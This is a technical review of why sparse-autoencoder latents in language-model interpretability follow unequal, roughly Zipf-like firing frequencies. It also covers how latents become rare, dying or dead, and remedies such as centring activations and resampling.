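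Adding a shift b solves the problem if b is large enough. With a = 1, b must be at least 7, 16 and 33 for Peter and Søgaard's three dictionaries. This minimum rises almost in proportion to k and hardly depends on N, so a single value of b works for dictionaries of different sizes only if k stays roughly the same.

Another solution is to cap the probabilities at 1. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) generates artificial data with firing probabilities of min(1, C/r^a), choosing C to give an average of 60 active features before the cap. With 16,384 features and a = 1, the cap would leave five features active on every input and lower the average from 60 to about 52. *SynthSAEBench* instead scales its power-law probabilities to lie between a minimum and a maximum that the user sets.

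Some latents in trained dictionaries do fire at close to the maximum frequency of 1. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports the firing frequency of the most active latent in each of a large collection of autoencoders. The median was between 0.990 and 0.999 for four types, including ReLU, and 0.597 for TopK. In the most extreme dictionary, 10.18% of latents fired more than 90% of the time. If that dictionary had 16,384 latents, these would fill the first three quarters of a logarithmic rank axis, and the curve would be almost flat over that range. Such a curve would not be a power law, so the shape isn't universal.

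#### Codebooks with k = 1

None of this applies to a codebook that chooses one code per token. Its frequencies add up to 1 and form a single probability distribution, as word frequencies do. With 10,000 codes and a = 1, the top code would fire on 10% of tokens, well below the ceiling. A codebook of that size with k = 8 could also follow a pure power law, but its top code would fire on 82% of tokens.

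When k is above 1, each firing frequency is a separate probability, so two latents can both fire on 80% of tokens. Dividing every frequency by k makes them add up to 1, but the results are shares of all firings, not probabilities of competing outcomes. This matters when comparing latents with words. *Zipfian Distributions in Child-Directed Speech* notes that the most common words are also less frequent than Zipf's law predicts. That is a fact about language, whereas latents with a large k would show some flattening whatever the text contained.

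### Whether sampling explains the drop at the rare end

Independent sampling noise does not explain the drop in Peter and Søgaard's counts. Under their fitted laws, even the last-ranked latent should fire at least a dozen times. At that rate, noise would shift a latent's measured frequency by around 30%, but it would leave fewer than one of 16,384 latents with no firings on average.

*Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, provides a second check. By its guideline, about 10% of latents in a well-trained dictionary stay silent over 100,000 tokens. For the smaller dictionaries, which have 32,768 latents and k = 50, that is about 3,300 latents. But with a = 1 and b = 6.8, even the rarest latent should fire 18 times in such a sample, so practically none should be silent.

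Clustered firing could explain much of this gap. If each latent fired in bursts of about 14 tokens and the bursts arrived independently, the same power law would leave 10% of the dictionary silent. Bursts that long are plausible for a latent that follows a topic through an article, but much less plausible for one that responds to a single unusual word. A lognormal with σ = 2 would leave about 6% silent even without clustering. *Llama Scope* attributes the silent latents to a mixture of extremely rare features and possible training failures.

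A sample of 100,000 tokens is too small to distinguish these explanations, but 100 million tokens would probably be enough. A latent on the power-law curve would then fire about 18,000 times, in nearly 1,300 bursts, and its frequency would be uncertain by only about 3%. If a latent were still far below the curve after that much text, sampling error would not explain the gap.

### Features nobody has seen

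The last step of the argument extends the power law from the latents in a dictionary to features outside it. Clauset and colleagues warn that distributions that are indistinguishable within the data can give enormously different predictions beyond it. In the earlier table, the power law with the same constant implies 3.8 million features that fire at least once per million tokens, while the lognormal implies about 32,500, nearly all of them already in the dictionary.

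Word frequencies give little reason to extrapolate a power law beyond the fitted range. Williams, Lessard and colleagues (2014), in *Zipf's law holds for phrases, not words*, find that the law for words holds over no more than three to four orders of magnitude before a clear break. *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws are Determined by the Expansion* describes a second slope among rare words, with an exponent above 2, so that a tenfold increase in rank cuts the frequency to less than a hundredth. Ayonrinde's good fit from rank 100 to rank 20,000 covers 2.3 orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from it also means going from latents to underlying features, which need not match the latents.

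### What survives, and who needs more

The evidence does support the weaker claim that, in the dictionaries with published fits, firing frequencies are extremely unequal and the curve falls with a slope near 1 over the middle ranks. That is enough for many purposes. BM25 search needs only unequal frequencies, and a researcher deciding how much text to run through a dictionary needs only a rough idea of how often the rare latents fire. Clauset and colleagues make a similar point about network engineers, who can plan for overloads without knowing whether file sizes follow an exact power law.

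Ayonrinde's test for dying latents depends more on the curve's exact shape, because it uses the fitted curve as a standard. It counts a latent as dying if the latent is among the rarest quarter and fires less than 60% as often as the curve predicts for its rank. The test would count all of the rarest 8,192 latents in the lognormal dictionary as dying if it used the power law in the table, even though nothing had gone wrong in training. An extra loss designed to revive them would then push the dictionary towards the assumed power law. That may still improve reconstruction, but the improvement has to be measured separately.

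Theories of scaling depend the most on whether the curve is really a power law. In the model of *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the best number of latents for the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−a/(1+β)), where β is the rate at which extra latents reduce the error on one feature. Which of the model's two regimes applies depends on whether the sum of these terms levels off or keeps growing as higher ranks are added. Measurements over a finite range of ranks can't determine this.

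## Why firing frequencies are so unequal

Whatever the exact formula, the most frequent latents in a typical dictionary fire thousands of times as often as the rarest. There are four main explanations. Text contains a few very common things and many rare ones, and the firing frequencies may reflect this. The training objective averages the error over tokens, which favours common features. Latents that fire often early in training may improve faster and then fire even more. Finally, latents can split or merge the network's underlying features, which changes the measured frequencies.

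### Frequencies inherited from text

A latent that fires only on the token "papers" has the same frequency as that token. A dictionary made entirely of such latents would reproduce the token frequencies of the text, which roughly follow Zipf's law.

*Tokenized SAEs*, a research post, reports that many latents in public dictionaries fire almost exclusively on one token, and attributes this to an imbalance in the training data. In OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, some short token sequences outnumber others by more than a million to one. The activation at the end of a passage also strongly resembles the activation for its last token alone. An autoencoder therefore trains repeatedly on near-copies of the same common activations, and it reconstructs common tokens more accurately than rare ones.

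The post proposes adding a lookup table, with one learned vector per token, to the output of the autoencoder's decoder, so the latents no longer have to encode which token is present. Fewer latents then respond to single tokens. In a small blind rating, the average complexity of TopK latents rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. If single-token latents produce much of the Zipf curve, the curve should change shape in these dictionaries. A test of this would have to account for dead latents, which made up 10% to 50% of the dictionaries for several GPT-2 layers.

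Single tokens cannot explain the most frequent latents, though. The most common word in a vocabulary of 50,000 makes up 2.8% of text under the formula Ayonrinde uses for written English. In the worked example, about 130 latents fire more often than that, and they account for 35% of all firings. These latents must respond to something broader than one word, such as a part of speech or a kind of document. Later layers also have latents that single tokens cannot explain. In layer 8 of one public dictionary, about 24% of latents respond to no short token sequence.

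Broader properties of text could also have unequal frequencies, since some subjects come up far more often than others. But nobody has a complete list of such properties with their frequencies, so this part of the explanation is harder to check than the part about tokens. The whole explanation would fail if a dictionary's firing frequencies followed the same curve on input where everything occurred equally often.

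### Random networks as a control

Researchers can test how much the inequality depends on what the language model has learned by training autoencoders on a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on the trained models and on several random versions. One version was the model before any training. Others had their trained weights replaced with random numbers of similar size, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

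Each latent's complexity was measured by how widely its activation spread over different tokens in the passages that activated it most. In the random models, a latent's activation was usually concentrated on one or a few tokens, such as "trainers", "papers" or "Stark". The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models, latents in later layers were no more complex than those in earlier ones.

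Random layers can preserve token frequencies. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z holds their strengths. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the strengths, so every feature is present on the same tokens as before. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, for which the argument is only approximate.

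This makes the data explanation more plausible, because latents can follow token frequencies even if the language model has learned nothing. However, Heap and colleagues looked at the strongest activations, while a firing frequency also includes weak ones that may occur on other tokens. Their autoencoders were also trained, so the objective and any training feedback could still have affected firing frequencies.

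Another of their controls comes closer to separating the effects of data and training. They kept the trained language model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The model then received no repeated words, and the latents' activation spread over many tokens. A steep rank-frequency curve in these dictionaries would have to come from the language model's weights, token positions or the autoencoder's training, rather than from word frequencies.

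### Why an average favours common features

If a dictionary has no latent for a feature that appears on a fraction f of tokens with strength s, the average squared error rises by roughly f·s². At equal strength, representing a feature found on 1% of tokens therefore reduces the error 100 times as much as representing one found on 0.01%. The rarer feature would have to be ten times as strong to reduce the error equally.

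Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, observed this preference in artificial data, where they knew the underlying features. They gave 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained four types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents. In one version of the data, the features' frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.0003% to 6.3%. On this data, all four types recovered almost exclusively the most frequent features.

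In that distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43% for nearly 99%. TopK, the most successful type of autoencoder, recovered 43% of the features. If these were the most frequent ones, the other 57% together made up little more than 1% of occurrences, so the autoencoder had little to gain from learning them.

Minimizing average error explains which features a dictionary contains better than it explains the slope of the frequency curve. If the underlying features follow a Zipf curve and a dictionary correctly represents the N most frequent ones, its own curve is the first N ranks of the underlying curve, with the same slope. Minimizing average error can cut off the rare end of an unequal distribution, but it doesn't favor any feature over another if all are equally common and equally strong.

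A researcher could test how much the objective contributes by giving errors on rare tokens more weight in the loss, so that every distinct token has the same total weight. If the dictionary still represented the same features at the same frequencies, averaging over tokens would not be the cause.

### Feedback during training

Ayonrinde suggests that small differences between latents at the start of training could grow. Latents that activate strongly early on receive more gradient, the signal that adjusts a network's weights, so they become more useful and fire on more tokens. Latents that seldom fire receive few updates and improve little. Ayonrinde compares this to preferential attachment, a theory of word frequencies in which words that are already common tend to be used even more, but presents the comparison as speculation and calls for work on an explicit mechanism.

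*Zipf's law arises naturally in structured, high-dimensional data* (Aitchison, Corradi and Latham, 2014) describes similar growth processes as a widely accepted explanation for the sizes of cities, but the explanations proposed for language as more controversial.

The standard model also assumes that new items keep arriving, but an autoencoder's dictionary has all its latents from the start. *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) lists this model, the Yule-Simon process, among the known sources of power laws. Most additions in the process copy an earlier item, so common items gain copies fastest, and the rest are entirely new items.

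The simplest version of this feedback, with a fixed number of latents, has an exact solution. Each latent starts with one count, and each new firing goes to a latent with probability proportional to its count so far. In the long run the frequencies follow an exponential distribution. With 32,768 latents, the most frequent would fire about 11 times as often as the average, compared with 500 times in the worked example. Feedback in real training could be stronger, but feedback alone doesn't naturally produce the observed curve.

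Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data provide more direct evidence. In a second version of the data, every feature was present on 0.625% of inputs. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the features, so almost no latents were left to be duplicates. If each latent fired when its feature was present, the rank-frequency curve was nearly flat. So feedback did not prevent the autoencoder from finding equally common features, even though its latents presumably started with some random advantages.

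The other three types of autoencoder recovered almost none of these features, although they explained about 67% of the variance in the data. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of inputs instead of for each input, found only 3 of the 3,200 features. If the firing frequencies of these autoencoders formed a steep curve, that would show that training can create inequality even when the data have none.

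Ayonrinde's before-and-after comparison is hard to reconcile with strong feedback. Training extended the Zipf fit from about rank 3,000 to about rank 24,000. If feedback had concentrated firings on a few latents, the curve should have become steeper. Instead, latents in the middle of the ranking seem to have caught up. The comparison is rough, since a curve fitted before training may differ from one fitted afterwards.

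Feedback cannot have produced the inequality in the untrained dictionary. One plausible cause is that activation vectors do not spread evenly in all directions. A random latent that points towards the region where most of them lie will score high on most tokens. Such inequality comes from the language model and its text, not from the autoencoder's training.

Retraining with different random starting weights would be a cleaner test of feedback. If early luck decides which latents become frequent, latents for the same property should have quite different frequencies in different runs, so stable frequencies would count against the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with the encoder directions frozen at random values, so that training could not refine what each latent responds to. If these dictionaries had the same slope as ordinary ones, this refinement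 could not be what produces the slope.

Even if feedback contributes little to the slope, it could still matter for the rarest latents, which get few chances to improve because they hardly ever fire.

### Splitting and merging

When a dictionary divides a property found on 10% of tokens among 100 non-overlapping latents, each fires on only about 0.1% of tokens. Sparsity encourages such splitting. For example, a dictionary can represent a P in a chemical formula with two latents, one for the letter P and one for chemistry, or with a single latent for the combination. The combined latent uses only one of the k latents allowed to fire on that token, which leaves room for another feature. Ayonrinde cites Bricken and colleagues' finding that a dictionary may contain dozens of latents for the letter P in different contexts.

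If a letter is present on 1% of tokens and a subject on 2%, and the two are independent, both are present on 0.02%. Latents for combinations of several properties would fire even less often. Multiplying many independent frequencies tends to produce a lognormal distribution, which the published fits could not rule out as an alternative to a power law.

Splitting can leave the slope unchanged. Suppose the underlying features follow f = C/r and the dictionary splits each one into ten equal latents. Each latent fires a tenth as often as the original feature, and its rank number is about ten times as large. These changes cancel, so the latents lie on the same line as the original features. If the features instead follow f = C/r^a with a other than 1, the line moves up or down but keeps its slope.

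Uneven splitting can produce a Zipf curve of latent frequencies even when the underlying features are all equally frequent. In the following invented example, the network represents 147 features, each on 10% of tokens, but the dictionary splits some of them into more latents than others.

| Features | Latents per feature | Frequency of each latent | Ranks of these latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 10% | 1 to 60 |
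| 30 | 2 | 5% | 61 to 120 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.3% | 121 to 180 |
| 15 | 4 | 2.5% | 181 to 240 |
| 12 | 5 | 2% | 241 to 300 |
| 10 | 6 | 1.7% | 301 to 360 |

Frequency multiplied by rank is the same at the last rank in each row, as Zipf's law requires. There is no evidence that autoencoders split features in these proportions, but the example shows that latents can follow a Zipf curve even when the underlying features do not.

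A merged feature fires more often than the separate features it replaces. A dictionary could split common features and merge rare ones, which would make its frequency curve flatter than that of the underlying features.

Researchers can check for splitting by choosing a property they can identify independently, such as Arabic script, and training dictionaries of several sizes on the same activations. If splitting occurs, larger dictionaries should have more latents for this property, and each should fire less often. If one latent kept matching the property's true frequency at every size, splitting would not explain that part of the curve. Researchers would need to test many such properties to learn much about the whole curve.

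### Forcing latents to fire equally often

In Ayonrinde's Feature Choice experiment, the dictionary with equal firing frequencies recovered over 10% less of the language model's loss than the one with Zipf frequencies. In theory, however, equal frequencies make each firing as informative as possible about the token if all latents carry roughly the same amount of information when they fire.

The flat version probably did worse because it requires every latent to fire equally often, however common or rare the property it represents. Ayonrinde used batches of 1,536 tokens and had 0.8% of latents active on the average token, so each latent had to fire on about 12 tokens per batch. A property present on 10% of tokens appears about 154 times in a batch, so a single latent would miss most of its occurrences. A property present on 0.01% of tokens appears in only about one batch in seven, yet its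 latent must fire about 12 times in every batch.

A flat dictionary could partly avoid this by splitting the common property among 12 or 13 latents and merging about 80 of the rare properties into one latent. The lower score suggests that this arrangement either works less well or is hard to learn.

The experiment favours unequal latents, but it does not distinguish between the four explanations, because they all predict the same outcome. A flat constraint on firing frequency would do harm if some features were more common in text than others, or if the objective favoured common features. It would also do harm if splitting had produced latents with different frequencies, because each latent would still need to fire on its own number of tokens.

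A flat constraint would also do harm if feedback had made the latents unequal earlier in training. Ayonrinde's recipe starts with a different autoencoder, which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch, and uses an extra loss meant to revive latents that fall below a Zipf curve. It adds the Feature Choice constraint only afterwards, during fine-tuning. If the flat version followed the same recipe, it had to undo existing inequality. Training both versions from scratch, along with a lognormal one, would give better evidence about which distribution works best.

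### General theories of Zipf's law

Zipf's law appears in so many unrelated places that some researchers have looked for a cause that does not depend on the subject. One family of theories attributes the law to hidden variables, and another attributes it to informative representations.

#### Hidden variables

Schwab (2013) showed in *Zipf's law and criticality in multivariate data without fine-tuning* that Zipf-like distributions arise when an unobserved variable affects many parts of a system. Aitchison, Corradi and Latham (2016) gave a simpler explanation in *Zipf’s Law Arises Naturally When There Are Underlying, Unobserved Variables* and extended it to words.

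They start from an equivalent way of stating Zipf's law. If words are grouped into equal ranges of frequency on a logarithmic scale, a word drawn at random from a text is about as likely to come from a rare group as from a common one. Each rare word is unlikely, but rare words are numerous enough to balance this almost exactly. The same is true in the worked example, where latents ranked 101 to 1,000 and those ranked 1,001 to 10,000 each account for 27% of firings.

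Zipf's law therefore requires a very broad range of frequencies, and most simple distributions are too narrow. Mixing several narrow distributions with different centres can produce a broad enough one. For example, English has a few common conjunctions and many nouns, most of which are rare. Aitchison and colleagues found that words as a whole follow Zipf's law, but the words within a single part of speech do not, except perhaps verbs. Part of speech explained 58% of the variance in log word frequency.

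A researcher could repeat this calculation on a dictionary by sorting its latents into types, such as single tokens, grammar and topics. Mixing would explain the curve if each type had a narrow range of frequencies and the types had different averages, but not if every type were as unequal as the whole dictionary. Aitchison and colleagues regard mixing as one of many possible routes to Zipf's law, which is why they introduced the measure.

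Their most general result is that Zipf's law emerges under mild conditions when each observation consists of many parts, such as the combined activity of many neurons. This is harder to apply to latents because the equivalent observation for an autoencoder would be the complete set of latents active on a token. Those sets could follow Zipf's law even if every individual latent fired equally often, so the result does not predict the rank-frequency curve of single latents.

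Word frequencies may take more than one factor to explain. *Unzipping Zipf's law* (Lestrade, 2017) used a computational model in which word classes differ in size and words differ in how specific their meanings are. Neither factor alone produced a Zipfian distribution, but the two together did. Latents face a similar trade-off, since a very specific latent describes its tokens well but is seldom useful.

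#### Informative representations

*Statistical Criticality arises in Most Informative Representations* (2018) approaches the power law by considering what makes a set of labels good. It uses two quantities, resolution, which measures how finely the labels divide the data, and relevance, which measures how much the labels differ in frequency. If every label occurs equally often, relevance is zero, because frequency doesn't distinguish any label from the others.

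Maximising relevance at a fixed resolution gives a power law. The number of labels that occur n times falls as 1/n^(1+μ), where μ is the relevance gained for each unit of resolution given up. Zipf's law is the case μ = 1, where the sum of relevance and resolution is largest. For a rank-frequency curve with exponent a, μ equals 1/a, so Peter and Søgaard's fits correspond to μ between about 0.83 and 1.

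*On sampling and modeling complex systems* (2013) suggests that Zipf's law may result from choosing variables that reveal a wide range of variation. A dictionary is also a chosen set of variables. But autoencoders are trained to minimise reconstruction error, not to maximise relevance, so the theory needs a further argument that minimising reconstruction error also maximises relevance.

*Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* goes further and treats a power law more or less as proof that the variables are informative. Ayonrinde's untrained dictionary is a reason for caution, because part of its curve was Zipfian even though no training had selected its latents for usefulness.

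The shape of the curve is weak evidence for any particular cause. *Universality of Zipf's Law* (2010) lists ten proposed mechanisms, from random typing to processes in which groups repeatedly merge and break apart.

### Which explanations can hold together

All four explanations can be true of the same dictionary, because they concern different steps. The text and the language model determine how often underlying features occur. The training objective affects which features get latents, splitting and merging determine how the features are divided among those latents, and feedback affects how well each latent learns its part. The explanations conflict only if someone claims that one of them accounts for the whole curve.

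Unequal frequencies in the data are the best-supported cause of the inequality. Token frequencies are extremely unequal, many latents follow single tokens, and a TopK autoencoder found nearly every feature when artificial data made them equally frequent. The bias toward common features is also well supported, but it depends on the data being unequal. Splitting certainly happens, but nobody has measured how much it changes the curve. Feedback has the least evidence as a cause of the slope.

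Korznikov and colleagues made the features in their artificial data independent of one another, which limits what the data can show about this ranking. Real features often occur together, and this makes an autoencoder more likely to form combined latents. A better experiment would keep all feature frequencies equal and gradually increase how often certain features coincide. If the latents' frequencies then became more unequal, splitting and merging would have caused the inequality, since the underlying features would still be equally frequent.

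## Rare, dying and dead features

A latent that responds to a subject found in one token in 100,000 should fire rarely. Other latents fire rarely or never because something went wrong in training, and a low frequency alone does not distinguish the two cases. The distinction matters to anyone interpreting the rare end of the frequency curve or paying to train a dictionary in which most latents may turn out to be useless.

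### Three definitions and a token count

A rare latent fires infrequently, but about as often as the fitted rank-frequency curve predicts. A dying latent still fires, but far less often than the curve predicts for its rank. Ayonrinde counts a latent as dying if it is in the rarest quarter and fires at less than 60% of its predicted frequency. In the worked example, the last of the 32,768 latents is expected to fire 1,160 times in 10 million tokens, so it would count as dying if it fired fewer than about 700 times.

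A latent is called dead if it never fires over a stated number of tokens, and that number varies between papers. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used 10 million tokens, and Gao and colleagues adopted the same window. Ayonrinde attributes the 10-million-token window to Bricken and colleagues, but they used one ten times as long. They counted 168 of the 4,096 latents in their main dictionary as dead because those latents did not fire on any of 100 million examples.

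Death rates from two papers are comparable only if both papers checked for firings over a similar number of tokens. If its firings are independent, a latent that fires on average on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of never firing, and so counting as dead, over 10 million tokens. The chance is 0.005% over 100 million tokens and 99% over 100,000, the sample size in Peter and Søgaard's study.

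How researchers sample tokens also matters. For their visualisations, Bricken and colleagues took only 10 tokens from each passage, so their 100 million tokens came from about 10 million passages. This sample is less likely to miss an unusual subject than one of the same size made up of complete passages.

### Whether rarity alone can silence a latent

Dead latents might just be in the tail of the power law, too rare to fire in the sample. The worked example doesn't support this, because a latent expected to fire 1,160 times will almost never have a count of zero. But much larger dictionaries contain much rarer latents and also have the highest death rates.

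Templeton and colleagues trained three ReLU autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model of early 2024. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which roughly 2%, 35% and 65%, respectively, were dead. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

The table below extends a power law with a = 1 to these sizes, assuming k = 300. A shift b between 20 and 28 keeps the top latent from firing on more than 100% of tokens and barely affects the rare latents. The fourth column assumes each latent fires in bursts averaging 14 tokens, the length that would reconcile the power law with the silent latents in *Llama Scope*.

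| Latents | Expected firings of the last latent in 10 million tokens | Silent if firings are independent | Silent if firings come in bursts of 14 | Reported dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 272 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 million | 59 | 0% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 34 million | 6 | 0.02% | 36% | 65% |

If firings were independent, about 8,000 latents in the largest dictionary would be silent, compared with the nearly 22 million (65%) reported dead. The true k could be lower, since 300 is an upper limit. With k = 100, the last latent would fire about twice and 4% of the dictionary would be silent, still far below the reported 65%.

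Bursts make a bigger difference. Bursts averaging 43 tokens would be enough to leave 65% of the largest dictionary's latents silent, so its death rate does not rule out rarity as the cause. The 4-million-latent dictionary is a better test, because bursts of that length would leave only 9% of its latents silent. Explaining the reported 35% would take bursts averaging about 130 tokens.

Other frequency curves would also produce too few dead latents. With a slope of 1.2, the steepest that Peter and Søgaard found, the rarest of the 4 million latents would still fire about 18 times. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2 would leave about 1% of that dictionary silent. Rarity probably contributes to the number of dead latents in the largest dictionary, but most of those in the middle one need another explanation.

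Most of the dead latents in the earlier dictionaries seem to result from a failure of training rather than from the layer having no more features to find. Bricken and colleagues kept finding additional, rarer features as they enlarged their dictionaries, even for a one-layer model. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues later trained a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 in which only 7% were dead. That low share supports this explanation unless the latents Gao and colleagues kept alive represent nothing.

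### Why a silent latent stays silent

When a latent's strength is zero on a token, neither its decoder column nor its encoder weights receive a gradient from that token. The decoder multiplies the column by zero, so changing the column would not alter the reconstruction. A small change to the encoder weights would not alter it either, because a latent whose score is below zero or outside the top k would still have a strength of zero.

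If a latent doesn't fire on any token, training never adjusts its own weights. The latent can fire again only if something outside it changes, such as the offset m that the encoder subtracts from every activation. In a TopK autoencoder, it can also start firing if other latents' scores fall.

Latents that once fired can stop firing for several reasons. In a ReLU autoencoder, the sparsity penalty lowers a latent's strength every time it fires, while the reconstruction error raises it if the latent is useful. If a latent contributes little, the penalty outweighs the reconstruction error, and the latent's scores can sink until none is above zero. Bricken and colleagues found that the number of dead latents also depends on the optimiser and grows when the learning rate is too high, the batches are too small, the data is redundant or training runs for too many steps.

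Each latent in a larger dictionary also has fewer firings to learn from. Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for convergence on GPT-4 activations grew roughly as N^0.65, where N is the number of latents. If k latents fire on each token, the average latent fires kT/N times over T training tokens, so with k fixed this number shrinks as N^(−0.35). The largest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries is 32 times the size of the smallest, and an increase of that size would give the average latent only 30% as many firings. Gao and colleagues note that the trend must eventually break, because otherwise the number of tokens that give each latent a gradient would approach zero.

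### Latents that start out dead

Some latents are dead before training begins. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained autoencoders with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within a single protein model, ESM3, death rates ranged from 20% to 80% across layers.

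They trace the difference to activation outliers, which are entries of the activation vector that are large on every input and vary little. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on the large entry adds about 10 to a latent's score on every token, so the latent always fires, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so it never fires. Only latents with a weight close to zero on that entry respond to the content of the input.

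The same thing happens in general if the average activation vector μ is long. A latent with encoder weights w has the score

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

at the start of training, when the offsets are zero. The first term is a constant shift and the second varies with the token. Simon and colleagues measure their relative size as

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ is the vector of the entries' standard deviations and the double bars denote length. For GPT-2, γ is below 1, and for AlphaFold3 it is about 15.

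The initial death rate follows from γ in a few steps. For randomly oriented weights, the shift varies from latent to latent along a bell curve whose width is proportional to ‖μ‖. The varying term has a bell curve of its own, with a width proportional to ‖σ‖. Over T inputs, its largest value is about q standard deviations above zero, where q is the level that a normal variable exceeds once in T draws. For T = 100,000, q is 4.26. A latent is dead if its shift is so far below zero that even this largest value cannot lift the score above zero. The probability of that is

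P(score never above zero) = Φ(−q/γ)

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y.

In a TopK autoencoder, a positive score is not enough, since the latent must also be among the k highest at least once. When γ is large, nearly the same latents win on every token, so the bar is almost fixed. Its height is t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/N), the level that a share k/N of the shifts exceeds, which gives

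P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t − q/γ)

The table applies both formulas to N = 8,192 and k = 64.

| γ | Score never above zero | Never in the top k |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 40 | 46% | 99% |

The first column can't rise above 50%, because half of random directions point towards the mean. The second approaches 1 − k/N, or 99.2%, where the same 64 latents fire on every token.

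Across 454 combinations of model and layer, Simon and colleagues found that γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second. The first formula somewhat overestimates death on layers where extreme activations are more common than in a normal distribution, because a rare extreme input can make a supposedly dead latent fire.

Outliers cannot explain why the share of dead latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries rose from 2% to 65%. All three dictionaries used the same layer, so γ was the same for each, and the formula for a ReLU autoencoder does not include the dictionary's size. Simon and colleagues also trained dictionaries with no dead latents on every language model they tried. Their finding explains the contrast between language and protein models better than the dead latents in very large dictionaries for language models.

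### Why training repairs the damage slowly

An autoencoder can in principle learn the offset, since m is one of its trained parameters. Simon and colleagues generated artificial activations with a chosen γ and tracked the dead latents over 2 million training steps to see how long this takes.

At γ = 20, the latents that had positive scores but never reached the top k revived within about 200,000 steps, because the activations of the winning latents fell and opened places in the top k. Freezing m barely changed this recovery.

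Latents with permanently negative scores took much longer to revive. Only a change in m could bring their scores above zero, so they stayed dead when m was frozen. At γ of 5 or less, m moved about 99% of the way to the mean within 200,000 steps. At γ = 20, it had moved about 90% of the way after 2 million steps. At γ of 30 or more, it had moved only 50% to 70% of the way, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead at the end.

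The delay has two causes. First, the encoder multiplies its weights by the input, so when the mean is large, a small change in the weights has a large effect, and the living latents soon learn to reconstruct the mean. The offset m is only added or subtracted, so it must move all the way to the mean. Second, once the living latents have captured the mean, little error remains to move m further.

Recovery also kills some latents. As the winning latents' activations fall, a few drop below zero on every input and join the latents that only m can revive.

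### Removing the mean

The direct remedy is to set m to the centre of the activations before training starts. This removes the shift w·μ, so no latent starts at a disadvantage. With this change alone, Simon and colleagues reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to near zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3.

Centring does not revive dead latents, and latents can still die for other reasons. Bricken and colleagues started m at the geometric median of their data, an average that extreme values affect less, and 4% of their latents still ended up dead. In the genome model Evo1, 4 of the 4,096 principal components, the main directions in which activations vary, contain 99% of the variance. Only latents aligned with those 4 directions can reach the top k, so 73% were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every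 direction reduced this to zero.

Simon and colleagues also tested whether the extra living latents were useful. In artificial data with known features, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its best-matching latent was 0.97 in centred dictionaries and 0.38 in uncentred ones. For ESM3, they counted how many of 187 known biological concepts had at least one latent that detected them reliably (an F1 score above 0.7, which requires few false alarms and few misses).

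| Latents | Concepts found without centring | Concepts found with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centred dictionary of 2,048 latents found more concepts than an uncentred one of 8,192. If about 75% of the larger dictionary was dead, as in the main uncentred run on the same layer, both would have had roughly 2,000 living latents. Centring would then have improved the latents as well as keeping more of them alive.

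A lower death rate does not guarantee a better dictionary. On ESM3, preprocessing with LayerNorm, which rescales each activation vector separately, lowered the death rate to about 20%, but the dictionary recovered fewer concepts than one trained without preprocessing.

### Resampling

The oldest remedy in this group replaces a dead latent's weights during training. Bricken and colleagues did this at steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a run of 1 million steps:

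1. They listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps. With 8,192 activation vectors per step, that is a window of about 102 million.
2. They measured the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 randomly chosen inputs.
3. For each dead latent they drew one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. They made that input, scaled to length 1, the latent's new decoder direction.
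5. They pointed its encoder weights in the same direction, at 20% of the average length among living latents, and set its threshold to zero.
6. They reset the optimiser's running averages for all the weights they had changed.

The short encoder vector makes the new latent fire only weakly, and only on inputs similar to the one it came from, so it disturbs the rest of the dictionary less. Even so, each round of resampling made the loss jump, and resampling too often made training diverge.

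Choosing badly reconstructed inputs puts new latents where the dictionary has gaps. But a badly reconstructed input may resemble nothing else, and a latent that starts there could end up memorising it. Bricken and colleagues report that resampling reduced the total loss and increased the number of latents in the part of the histogram where almost all were interpretable. This is evidence that many resampled latents became useful, but the count covers the whole dictionary, so it does not give the share of resampled latents that did.

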